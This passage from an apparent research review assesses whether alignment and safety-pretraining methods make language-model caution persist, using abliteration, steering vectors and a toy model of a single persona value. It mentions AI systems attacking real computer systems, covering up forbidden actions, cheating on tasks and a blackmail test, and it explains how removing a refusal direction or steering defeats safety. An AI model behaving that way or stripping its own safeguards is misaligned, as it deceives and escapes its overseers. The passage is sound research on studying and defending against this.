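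The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning in a model the size of Claude Haiku. That is encouraging given OpenAI's result, but the two companies tested persistence differently. Anthropic's training tasks rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. Training that rewards finishing a task by any means would be a harder test, and Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage it.

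There are also signs that this training doesn't fully instill the character. After it, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

A later assessment from Anthropic, Lindsey's (2026) *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. It also lists recent misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods don't prevent all misconduct.

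The two accounts can be reconciled. Kutasov and colleagues searched through many datasets and reported which ones generalized best, while Lindsey describes what often happens. The 15% result, from examples of good actions without much reasoning, is itself a case of poor generalization. It is still uncertain how broadly training on the better datasets generalizes. A chat about a dilemma is quite different from a fictional blackmail test, but the ethical problem is hard to miss in both. Many real failures happen in the middle of a technical task, where the model first has to notice that there is a problem.

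### Persistence and mechanism

Most of this evidence comes from Maini, Tice, Kutasov and their respective colleagues measuring how their models behaved, and Kutasov's team says it can't fully explain why its methods work. O'Brien and colleagues perturbed activations to test their safeguard, but left the question of what ignorance looks like inside a network for later work. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) intervenes inside the models through abliteration, which removes the refusal direction. This kind of test is much more informative about how caution is represented in a model than further fine-tuning would be.

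Caution that depends on a single control, rather than being diffuse, can still survive fine-tuning if the control starts far enough from the point where behavior changes. Suppose one shared persona value z determines how a model behaves, and the model misbehaves when z exceeds 0.75. Ordinary pretraining leaves z at 0, and pretraining with many good examples leaves it at −2. If fine-tuning then raises z by 1, the first model ends at 1 and misbehaves, while the second ends at −1 and does not.

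| | Ordinary pretraining | Pretraining with good examples |
|---|---|---|
| z before fine-tuning | 0 | −2 |
| z after fine-tuning | 1 (misbehaves) | −1 (behaves well) |
| z in the original model, with steering that adds 3 | 3 (misbehaves) | 1 (misbehaves) |

The second model passes the fine-tuning test that the first one fails, but both depend entirely on one number, and one steering vector defeats both. In a behavioral experiment, the second model's safety would look deeper. It is deeper in the sense that it takes more training to corrupt, but its mechanism is no more spread out than the first model's.

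Something learned in pretraining can also last without controlling refusal, as Reblitz-Richardson found with moral content in OLMo-3 7B. Moral lessons in the pretraining data could strengthen a model's representation of morality and leave its refusal direction as fragile as before. The models that Tice and colleagues released would allow a direct check, since they had identical post-training and differ only in the text about AI they were trained on. An experimenter could compute a direction for declining harmful actions in each model, remove it, and keep removing whatever direction replaced it. If the model trained on text about well-behaved AI needed many more removals before it misbehaved, its caution would be spread more widely and redundantly. If it failed after the same one or two removals, the pretraining would have changed where refusal is controlled without making that control more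 redundant.
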